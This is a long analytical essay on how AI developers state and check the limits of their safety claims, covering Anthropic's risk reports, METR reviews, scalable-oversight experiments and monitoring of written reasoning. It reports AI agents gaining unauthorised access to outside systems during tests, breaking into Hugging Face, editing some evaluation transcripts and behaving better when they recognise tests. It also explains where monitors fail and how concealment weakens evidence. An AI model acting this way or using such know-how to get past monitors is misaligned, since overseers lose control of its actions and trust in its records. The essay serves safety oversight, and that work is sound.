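The threshold for automated AI research shows why Anthropic became dissatisfied with fixed definitions. Version 3.0 defined the threshold in terms of compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. It revised the definition again in July.

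A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if progress doubles to two years' worth in one year, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, so doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

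The July change concerns what happens when other sources of progress decline. Suppose that without AI tools, growth would have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year, but the tools keep it at ninefold. (The threefold rate is hypothetical.) AI has then doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been, since two threefold increases make a ninefold one. The threshold is still not crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify self-reinforcing progress.

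That is a reasonable aim, and Mowshowitz considers the new wording harder to follow but fine. But Anthropic could now come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Thirteen conditions, then one paragraph

Anthropic kept its table of conditions when it rewrote the policy. The table appears in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from 10 February, and in the Risk Report that accompanied the new policy two weeks later.

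The table still has thirteen rows, but one condition has been replaced by another. The dropped condition, from the pilot report, was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. By February Anthropic expected major technology companies, including in some cases other frontier developers, to make substantial use of Opus 4.6. It therefore dropped the condition and argued separately that sabotage inside those companies was unlikely, which is what a developer should do when it can no longer rely on an assumption.

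The new condition is that no model has become dramatically better at subtle harmful actions. Anthropic says that no single test could show whether this condition holds, but that a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of harmful side tasks that the pilot report also used, would clearly be a reason for concern.

Several other limits are set relative to a reference model and moved when that model changed. The pilot allowed less than three months of progress beyond Opus 4, and the February table allows the same amount beyond Opus 4.6. Moving the baseline can hide a large cumulative change, as it could with retrained medical software. Here the new baseline was justified because Anthropic had assessed Opus 4.6 afresh. The 60% figure has the advantage of staying the same when the reference model changes.

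In February, Anthropic also argued that nearly all its other models had similar audit results and uses, were much weaker than Opus 4.6, or had fewer opportunities to do harm. Two variants fitted these descriptions less well, so it ran short behavioural tests on them. A version of Opus 4.6 trained to refuse less, which the company uses mainly for safety testing, scored modestly higher on measures of deception and self-preservation, but within the range of recent models. Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for classified government work, cooperated more with apparent misuse, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. Anthropic judged that this mattered little for sabotage, but it shows that light retraining can change behaviour outside its target.

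In its April update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept a section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment" but listed no observations in it. Its single paragraph repeats the February warning that fine-tuning can alter a model's alignment and adds that the company is "likely to redo our analysis for new training runs" that could plausibly change the result.

Many of the February conditions could fail without any new training run. A government might come to rely on Claude, or Anthropic might move a model to a setting where few staff can see its work. The Mythos Preview analysis also has a condition of this sort, in an earlier section where Anthropic left out harm through outside organisations because only a small group of customers had access. Opening the same model to everyone would have invalidated that assumption.

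The April update does state other limits. Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and said this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

Mythos Preview appeared to be Anthropic's best-aligned model so far, yet the company rated it riskier than any earlier model. A better-behaved model can still add risk if it is more capable. For example, if a new model attempted harmful actions half as often as the old one but succeeded three times as often when it tried, harm would rise by half.

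| Document | Main models | Rating for misalignment | How it treats later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Thirteen conditions |
| Two reports, February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Thirteen conditions, one of them new |
| Update, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A likely new analysis after relevant training runs |
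| Risk Report, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low | Limited to present models, with a warning about one claim that supports many others |

The documents are too few and too different in purpose to show a steady move away from written conditions. The abrupt change came in April, and Anthropic's published reasons for the new policy do not explain it.

### August 2026: from "very low" to "low"

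On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had described alignment risk as "low", but the detailed section said "very low". Seven weeks later, the company's official rating of alignment risk was "low".

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An outside firm had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during an AISI test in which the model had internet access by design. In all of these cases, the testers had deliberately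 turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.

Both disclosures came after the coverage date. Under the policy, Anthropic may include newer information but doesn't promise that it will be complete. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI's test when it published the report.

#### One claim that supports the others

The report's argument about misalignment starts from a formula. For each kind of misalignment that might arise by accident, Anthropic multiplies three quantities and then adds up the results:

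Risk = sum of (*p* × *h* × *u*)

- *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs.
- *h* is the harm to expect if it does.
- *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Anthropic applies this formula to misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Mowshowitz points out that the formula is true by definition, so the only difficulty is estimating its terms.

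Most of those estimates depend on the first of the report's eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could deliberately evade Anthropic's monitoring, so a lack of worrying evidence is much less reassuring if the models have them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did, and it lists the possibility that it is wrong about covert capabilities among the report's limitations.

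If models are better at concealment than assumed, the estimated chance of misalignment and the estimated share of harm that safeguards miss could both be too low. In an invented example, Anthropic puts the chance of unknown, widespread misalignment at 1% and expects its safeguards to miss 20% of the harm, so the expected harm is 0.2% of the potential harm. If the models turn out to be good at concealment, clean test results are weaker evidence, so the chance might be 10%, and the safeguards might miss 90% of the harm. The expected harm would then be 9% of the potential harm, or 45 times as much.

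Anthropic was less confident about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, because tests are more likely to miss it. Mowshowitz finds that part of the argument weak. He notes that one such context could be when a model is confident that nobody is testing it. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it assumes, because it discovered its three hacking incidents only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

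Anthropic's claims implied that the risk from accidental misalignment was very low, but it raised the rating to "low", more because of greater uncertainty than because of a measured increase in danger. It also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz observes that the total could not have been lower than that, and he agrees with the higher rating.

#### Which models the rating covers

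The misalignment argument concerns Mythos 5 and Model 2. The report also describes Model 1, another internal model, as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely. The company considered whether current models might corrupt their successors, but it did not assess the risks that more capable future models would themselves pose. Mowshowitz would have liked a forecast, though he accepts that the report was already 186 pages long.

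Anthropic's policy attaches no action to a change from "very low" to "low", whereas a reactor operator who passes a limit knows what to do next. According to Axios, the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Readers of the August report learn that Anthropic is less sure than it was, but they have to look elsewhere to find out what would make it stop.

### METR's objections on automated research

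In February Anthropic also argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that the tests could no longer rule much out. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish 16 people who each put the chance at 40% from 16 who thought it impossible.

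Five of the employees did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, and four switched to it. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR expected the company to correct that statement. It saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, although it had only summaries of them. But it objected that contacting only those who gave worrying answers could bias the results in one direction. The survey's title and headings also suggested that its purpose was to rule the threshold out.

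METR's larger objection was to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but progress might still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and humans only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but wanted the company to argue for it explicitly.

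In the summary it published on 8 May, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. In its separate review of the sabotage report, METR also agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak and said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents.

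Months of uneventful use may support a rating that a developer has already given a model, but that evidence isn't available when the developer first rates the model and decides whether to release it. It also provides little information about a successor with new abilities.

METR began its outside review on 6 March and stated that it covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had already published its analysis of Mythos Preview, so the review did not cover the company's most capable model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

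The February section on automated research had its own trigger, which required Anthropic to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 lacked these abilities. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it doesn't commit the company to any limit on how it uses the model.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave similar gaps. Google DeepMind's rule for reassessing a changed model, like Anthropic's April paragraph, doesn't specify in advance which changes would qualify. OpenAI's framework scored zero for how often the company retests models. The EU's Code requires both companies to give the AI Office a list of conditions, but the public has no right to see it.

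METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) makes the developers easier to compare. In this pilot exercise, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, particularly the risk of rogue deployments, in which agents operate without the company's authorisation. METR gives the assessment period, 16 February to 16 March 2026, at the top of the report, so readers can see at once that the findings don't extend to an agent introduced in April. The dates don't show whether a company changed its monitoring after that period, so they work best alongside listed conditions.

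### Mythos 5.1 and the case for keeping both

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 after the August coverage date. The system card describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks, abilities that the August argument assumed were weak. Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight, but that evidence is less reassuring if a model is good at concealment.

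With a fixed limit, such as February's 60% on SHADE-Arena, readers could compare the new model's score with a number Anthropic chose before it knew the result. They would not have to decide whether Mythos 5.1 was "significantly more capable" overall. A model can improve greatly at concealment and only modestly at other things, and the August argument is much more sensitive to concealment.

Repeated assessment has the advantage that it can account for problems the listed conditions don't cover. None of the numbers in the February table concerned a test environment that somebody had accidentally connected to the internet. Anthropic could still consider the resulting incidents in August because it was reconsidering the whole argument. A company that checked only its listed numbers might have left the rating unchanged.

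The February table already allowed for both. A failed condition only called the old argument into doubt. Whether the argument still held remained a matter of judgement, but the question became harder to avoid.

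## What evidence shows where a technique stops working

In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic did not explain why its argument allowed three months of progress rather than two or six. A developer could base such numbers on evidence of where each technique fails, much as aircraft engineers load a wing until it breaks to find its limit. But most published evidence about AI safety techniques comes from tests the techniques passed, which are usually a weaker guide to their limits.

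### What a thousand clean tests can prove

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 disguised requests to a classifier, and it blocks them all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The developer can be 95% confident that the classifier misses no more than about 0.3% of such requests, which could still mean as many as about 30,000 misses in ten million similar attempts.

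Dividing 3 by the number of tests is a quick way to get the same bound. The chemistry company would need about 30,000 tests without a miss to support its claim of one miss in 10,000. A classifier that missed five times as often as claimed would get through 1,000 tests without a miss about 61% of the time.

The calculation also depends on future requests resembling the tests, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. This is a reasonable assumption for accidental failures, as long as people keep using the model in the same way. Attackers break it by looking for the requests most likely to get through, changing their approach after each refusal and repeating whatever works. A classifier might miss only one in a million of the disguised requests that testers can think of. But if somebody posts one of those misses online and 5,000 people copy it, nearly all of them will succeed.

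Evidence about attackers is more useful if it measures how much effort they need, as Anthropic's public challenge did in 2025. Even then, the evidence covers only attackers no better than the testers. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it might in future face attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate. It set a goal of building an automated red team that could match the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, and announced in October 2026 that it had met it.

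### One technique against stronger models

A developer can learn more by making the task harder until the technique fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this for oversight of strong models by weaker ones. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret enemy through discussion and voting.
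- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the opponent's is *A*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

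1 / (1 + 10^((*A* − *O*)/400))

An overseer wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. Because the decline is gradual, a developer has to decide how much failure to accept before it can locate a boundary. An overseer that must win 95% of the time needs a lead of about 510 points.

A generally weaker model can have such a lead if the game favours overseers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor leads by 700 points when it watches a model of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability the watched model gains adds one point to its rating in the game. The monitor then meets the 95% standard until the watched model is about 190 points stronger in general ability. If each general point adds two points in the game, the limit is about 95.

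Engels and colleagues found that these slopes varied widely. In Debate, better models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from general ability than inspectors did, because stronger models were more likely to produce a flaw that worked at all, not because they hid flaws better. A developer that looked only at the win rate might therefore have tried to fix the wrong problem.

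The researchers then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. They set the final model 400 points above the first overseer on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of general ability, and chose the best number of links for each game. The estimated chance that every link would hold was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. It was higher for Debate, at 51.7%, but a judge in that game would be right half the time by guessing.

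These percentages are not reliable enough to use in a safety case. The models were deceptive only because the researchers prompted them to be, the hidden flaws were often obvious to humans, and a simulated escape is very different from a real one. The estimates also assume that the straight-line trends fitted to the tested models continue outside the tested range. But a developer could use the same method on its own monitor, testing it against a series of its own models and plotting how quickly the monitor's performance declines.

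### Why training compute is a poor boundary

A developer needs a measure of capability to state a capability limit. Training compute is an attractive measure because the developer can count the operations without running any tests. The EU's AI Act uses it to determine which models are presumed to pose systemic risk.

Compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported California's law, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. The lower threshold would bring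 more models under the rules, but it would not help a developer that tested a monitor on one model and then trained a much better one with the same compute.

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss instead. This measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal resembles an operating envelope for monitoring, with a capability limit and a condition for moving it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

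In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a limit, mainly that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

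Kaplan would still track loss, but would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to escape monitoring is the most relevant of these additions for a developer that relies on a monitor, because it can improve much faster than the model's overall capability.

Even with a better index, margins would be hard to interpret. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike temperature, where one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. A measure without equal steps can still show whether a model is above or below a boundary, but not how far away it is. A developer that stays ten points below its limit therefore can't assume that those ten points represent as much improvement as the previous ten.

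### From one agent to a team

A technique can also fail when the deployment changes but the model doesn't. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks. The teams did better on business goals but followed ethical specifications less closely. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) then investigates why.

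In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 patients in the test set, 28 had sepsis. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 patients, and so catch at most half of the cases, which meant the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

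In a second task, agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles. Most of the popular articles were misinformation, so the agents again could not meet both goals. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below those of a single agent.

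| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12 to 17 points lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on the news program and the largest on the other task. Someone who tested only the news program would have concluded that teams of Mythos Preview agents were nearly as safe as a single agent.

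The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their own parts of the program, so teams were less likely to test the finished product, notice that it would miss patients and try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. The same explanation worked less well for the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

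Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to give one programmer the authority to change anything that violated it. With both measures, teams scored about as well as single agents on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the news task.

All of these models came from Anthropic, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard of safe behaviour, which is debatable when no choice meets both goals. Still, a gap of 59 points is hard to dismiss. A developer that has tested only single agents should list "one agent" as a deployment condition in its safety claim. A developer that has tested teams should record which agent was responsible for safety, because the same nine agents may behave differently if none of them has that role.

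### Conditions for monitoring written reasoning

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. Research and incidents from 2025 and 2026 at least show which conditions matter for monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

Much of the recent evidence comes from *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) and from an incident in July 2026, when agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable*, by the blogger Henry (2026), compares the published investigations.

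| Condition | Evidence that it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model has to write down its reasoning to do the harmful task | Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without doing so (Lindsey) |
| The monitor can tell from the text what the model is doing | OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lindsey) |
| Training has not taught the model to leave incriminating thoughts out | Anthropic found in 2025 that its training pressure on Opus 4's reasoning might not have been negligible |
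| The monitor is running | OpenAI's was not running during the Hugging Face incident (Henry) |
| The record is intact | METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated (Henry) |
| Somebody can act on an alert in time | OpenAI estimates that its monitor would have alerted staff over a day before the breach (Henry) |

The estimate in the last row is encouraging, but it is OpenAI's own, and an alert prevents a breach only if the staff who receive it respond correctly.

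Developers can measure where the first condition stops holding. They can give a model problems of increasing difficulty and have it answer without writing anything first. If it can solve a problem this way, a clean written record is little evidence that it didn't plan something equally difficult. Suppose one model can solve problems that take a person two minutes, and its successor can solve problems that take 20. (These figures are invented.) Developers could then no longer rely on the same monitor to catch plans of between two and 20 minutes' difficulty.

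Developers may eventually get around this by inspecting a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic already runs some monitors built on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A safety case can therefore count them as a second check, but it should still hold without them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted by Henry).

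### What blurs the edge

Even a well-designed test can misjudge where a technique stops working. The most familiar reason is incomplete elicitation, because someone with better prompts, tools or more money may get more from the same model than its testers did.

Poor elicitation causes two errors in tests of a monitor. The developer underestimates the model's ability. It also overestimates the monitor's ability, because the monitor was tested only against a model performing below its best. Both errors make the margin look wider than it is.

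Tests also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. One of its creators helped write a harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 13.4% at its release in early 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Tests of safety techniques have the same weakness. If two monitors both catch all 200 staged attacks, the developer can't tell which will fail first against a stronger model.

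A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Suppose it misbehaves in 5% of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer measures a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true figure. Running more tests of the same kind would make this wrong figure look more precise. Researchers can suppress the internal signals that accompany recognition, as they did with Sonnet 4.5, but the method depends on finding the right signals. Developers can also make tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on tasks from actual use, but a capable model may learn to recognise those too.

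#### Abrupt changes

The first safety frameworks spaced their tests on the assumption that dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly, but Engels and colleagues give one reason to doubt this. They checked their method on a simple counting game, where models' skill stayed low until their general ability passed a certain point. Skill then rose steadily and levelled off once the models had found the best strategy. A developer that tested only models below that point would have seen no improvement and expected none from stronger models.

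The overall rate of progress can also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI had published for models released since 2022. Loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss on one company's code does not measure danger, and few of the models came after the change. But Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence by April of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A developer that sets its margin from several years of past growth may therefore make it too small.

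### Planted flaws and real incidents

When a developer audits an ordinary model and finds nothing, either the model is sound or the audit missed something. Researchers can separate these possibilities by training a model to have a particular flaw and giving it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. They can then measure how often the audit misses the flaw. If they include some unaltered models, they can also measure false alarms.

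These studies are usually small. Anthropic trained three saboteur models for one of its studies. By the same calculation as before, a technique that caught three out of three independent models could still miss up to 63% of similar ones. Catching 20 out of 20 would lower that bound to 14%.

The bigger difficulty is again that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. A flaw planted by researchers may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, as METR argued about Anthropic's early exercises. Researchers can reduce this problem by planting increasingly subtle flaws until the audit starts to miss them. That would at least show where the audit fails on planted flaws, and if the audit missed an obvious one, the developer would have good reason to stop relying on it.

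Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial flaws and can expose conditions that nobody had thought to test, like the contractors' platforms where Anthropic's classifiers never ran. After its models gained access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models that it had described in earlier system cards: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents showed that these faults could affect real organisations when a model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic has since found evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技.

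Incidents are much less useful for estimating how often a technique fails. Developers know only about the failures somebody noticed, and often don't know how many similar situations passed without trouble. A year without incidents may mean that the safeguards worked, that nobody tried to defeat them, or that nobody was checking for failures.

Investigators also need good records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. Henry notes that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions examining the model's internal activity. A developer that wants to learn from incidents should keep a working copy of every model it runs and logs that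 the model can't edit.

### How far beyond today's model to test

A developer has to test a technique against a stronger model than the one it has measured, because elicitation can miss some of a model's capabilities and future models will be more capable. The developer can work out how much stronger the test model has to be with a short calculation.

The calculation uses METR's measure of ability, the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Suppose a developer's tests give a time horizon of six hours. It believes that better elicitation would multiply this by 1.5, expects time horizons to double every four months, and will review its safety claim in three months. (All these figures are invented.)

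| Step | Calculation | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in tests | – | 6 hours |
| With better elicitation | 6 × 1.5 | 9 hours |
| At the next review | 9 × 2^(3/4) | About 15 hours |

The developer must therefore show that its technique works against models with a time horizon of about 15 hours, two and a half times the measured figure. The last step assumes that the claim also covers new versions released before the review. If the developer promised not to change the model, it could allow for less growth, but it would still have to allow for some, because people would keep finding better prompts and tools.

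The result is sensitive to the rate of progress and to how often the developer reviews the claim. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, or every 109 days by its older method. With a doubling time of 89 days, the developer would have to test up to a time horizon of about 18 hours. If it assumed the four-month doubling time but reviewed the claim only every six months, it would have to test up to about 25 hours.

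A model with a 15-hour time horizon would fail half of the 15-hour tasks but succeed at some that take 30 hours, and one success may be enough to do serious harm. A developer might prefer to know which tasks a model almost never completes, but rare successes are hard to measure. It is also hard to measure which tasks a model almost always completes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a time horizon at 99% reliability would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

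The developer may not have a model with a 15-hour time horizon to test against. It could use a stronger internal model, if it has one, or let human experts help the existing model during the tests. It could also pair the existing model with weaker monitors, plot how performance falls as the capability gap grows, and extrapolate, as Engels and colleagues did. Extrapolating requires the fewest resources but depends most on progress being smooth.

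Finding long enough tasks is another obstacle. Most of the tasks behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A developer with good tests up to 11 hours could still make a claim if it reviewed the technique every month, because the model's time horizon would reach only about 10.7 hours before the next review. If its tests stopped at eight hours, frequent reviews would not be enough, because better elicitation alone could already raise the time horizon to nine hours.

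## How to write the limits of one safeguard

A developer that knows roughly where a safeguard stops working has to record that point so that customers, regulators and its own staff can act on it. The elements of such a record already exist in published practice, scattered across several industries. A developer could combine them in a form of about two pages and complete one for each combination of safeguard and harm.

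### The form

AI developers' documents are weakest on who monitors each limit and what that person must do when it fails. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) covers both. Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, wants companies to monitor the assumptions behind their safety arguments. For each warning sign, a company records the assumption at stake, how and when somebody will check it, and what to do if it has failed. The checker may need to come from an independent organisation, because project managers face conflicting pressures. Leveson also wants companies to decide what to do in advance, when people have less reason to explain a warning away.

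The chemistry company from the earlier examples might complete the form like this. (All its numbers are invented.)

| Field | The company's entry | Where the field comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier keeps expected chemical attacks by users at or below 0.001 a year | The objective of a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe it |
| Models covered | Version 2 only, from 1 March to 31 August | Coverage dates in Anthropic's risk reports, and Buhl and colleagues' time limit |
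| Capability limit | 110 correct answers out of 200 on a test of solving laboratory problems, with safeguards off and the best known prompts (version 2 gets 90) | Capability thresholds in safety frameworks |
| Deployment conditions | Text chat in 12 tested languages, no file tools, no memory between chats, classifier on for every account including contractors', users barred after 50 attempts | Application conditions in railway signalling |
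| Threats included | Up to 12 amateurs a year, each working alone with one account | The EU Code's rule on naming the attackers that security must stop |
| Threats excluded | Funded teams, anyone with several accounts, anyone who steals the model | Anthropic's exclusions for theft of its models |
| Margin | 0.0009 attacks a year with every quantity at its limit | Speed margins for aircraft |
| Evidence | 30,000 disguised requests without a miss, and experts' estimates of an amateur's odds | Red-team testing in AI safety cases |
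| Triggers | Listed in the next table | The EU duty to state conditions, and Anthropic's thirteen conditions |
| Watcher, action and deadline | Listed in the next table | Leveson, and American reactor licences |

The company chose its limits so that the claim holds even if all of them are reached at once. The experts think that an amateur with an answer from version 2 has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out an attack, and that a model scoring 110 would raise this to 1.5 in 100. With 12 amateurs, 50 attempts each and one miss per 10,000 attempts, the expected number of attacks is 12 × 0.005 × 0.015 = 0.0009 a year.

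The 30,000 tests support that miss rate only for attackers who resemble the testers.

| Trigger | Who watches | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new model version is ready | Head of testing | Test it and complete a new form | Before release |
| Version 2 scores above 100 in a monthly retest | Head of testing | Bar users after 25 attempts | One week |
| Somebody plans to change a deployment condition | Release manager | Test the classifier with the change | Before launch |
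| A harmless planted request that the classifier should block gets through on any platform | Engineer on call | Shut that platform | One hour |
| The classifier misses two of the week's 1,000 test attacks | Head of the red team | Block all advanced chemistry until the repair | One day |
| An excluded attacker appears | Head of security | Bar the accounts, and require proof of identity for advanced chemistry | One day, with a full review in 30 |
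| The model gives a harmful answer that nobody can explain | Safety officer | Block all advanced chemistry | One day |

The trigger for test scores is 100, ten below the limit, because users may find better prompts before August.

A threshold of two misses keeps false alarms rare but is slow to detect small rises in the miss rate. If the true rate is still one in 10,000, two or more misses in 1,000 attacks will happen by chance about once every four years. If the rate rises to one in 500, each weekly test has a 59% chance of detecting it. A rise to one in 2,000 would already take the risk over the promised limit, but the weekly test would take about 11 weeks on average to detect it, so the company should also count misses over several months.

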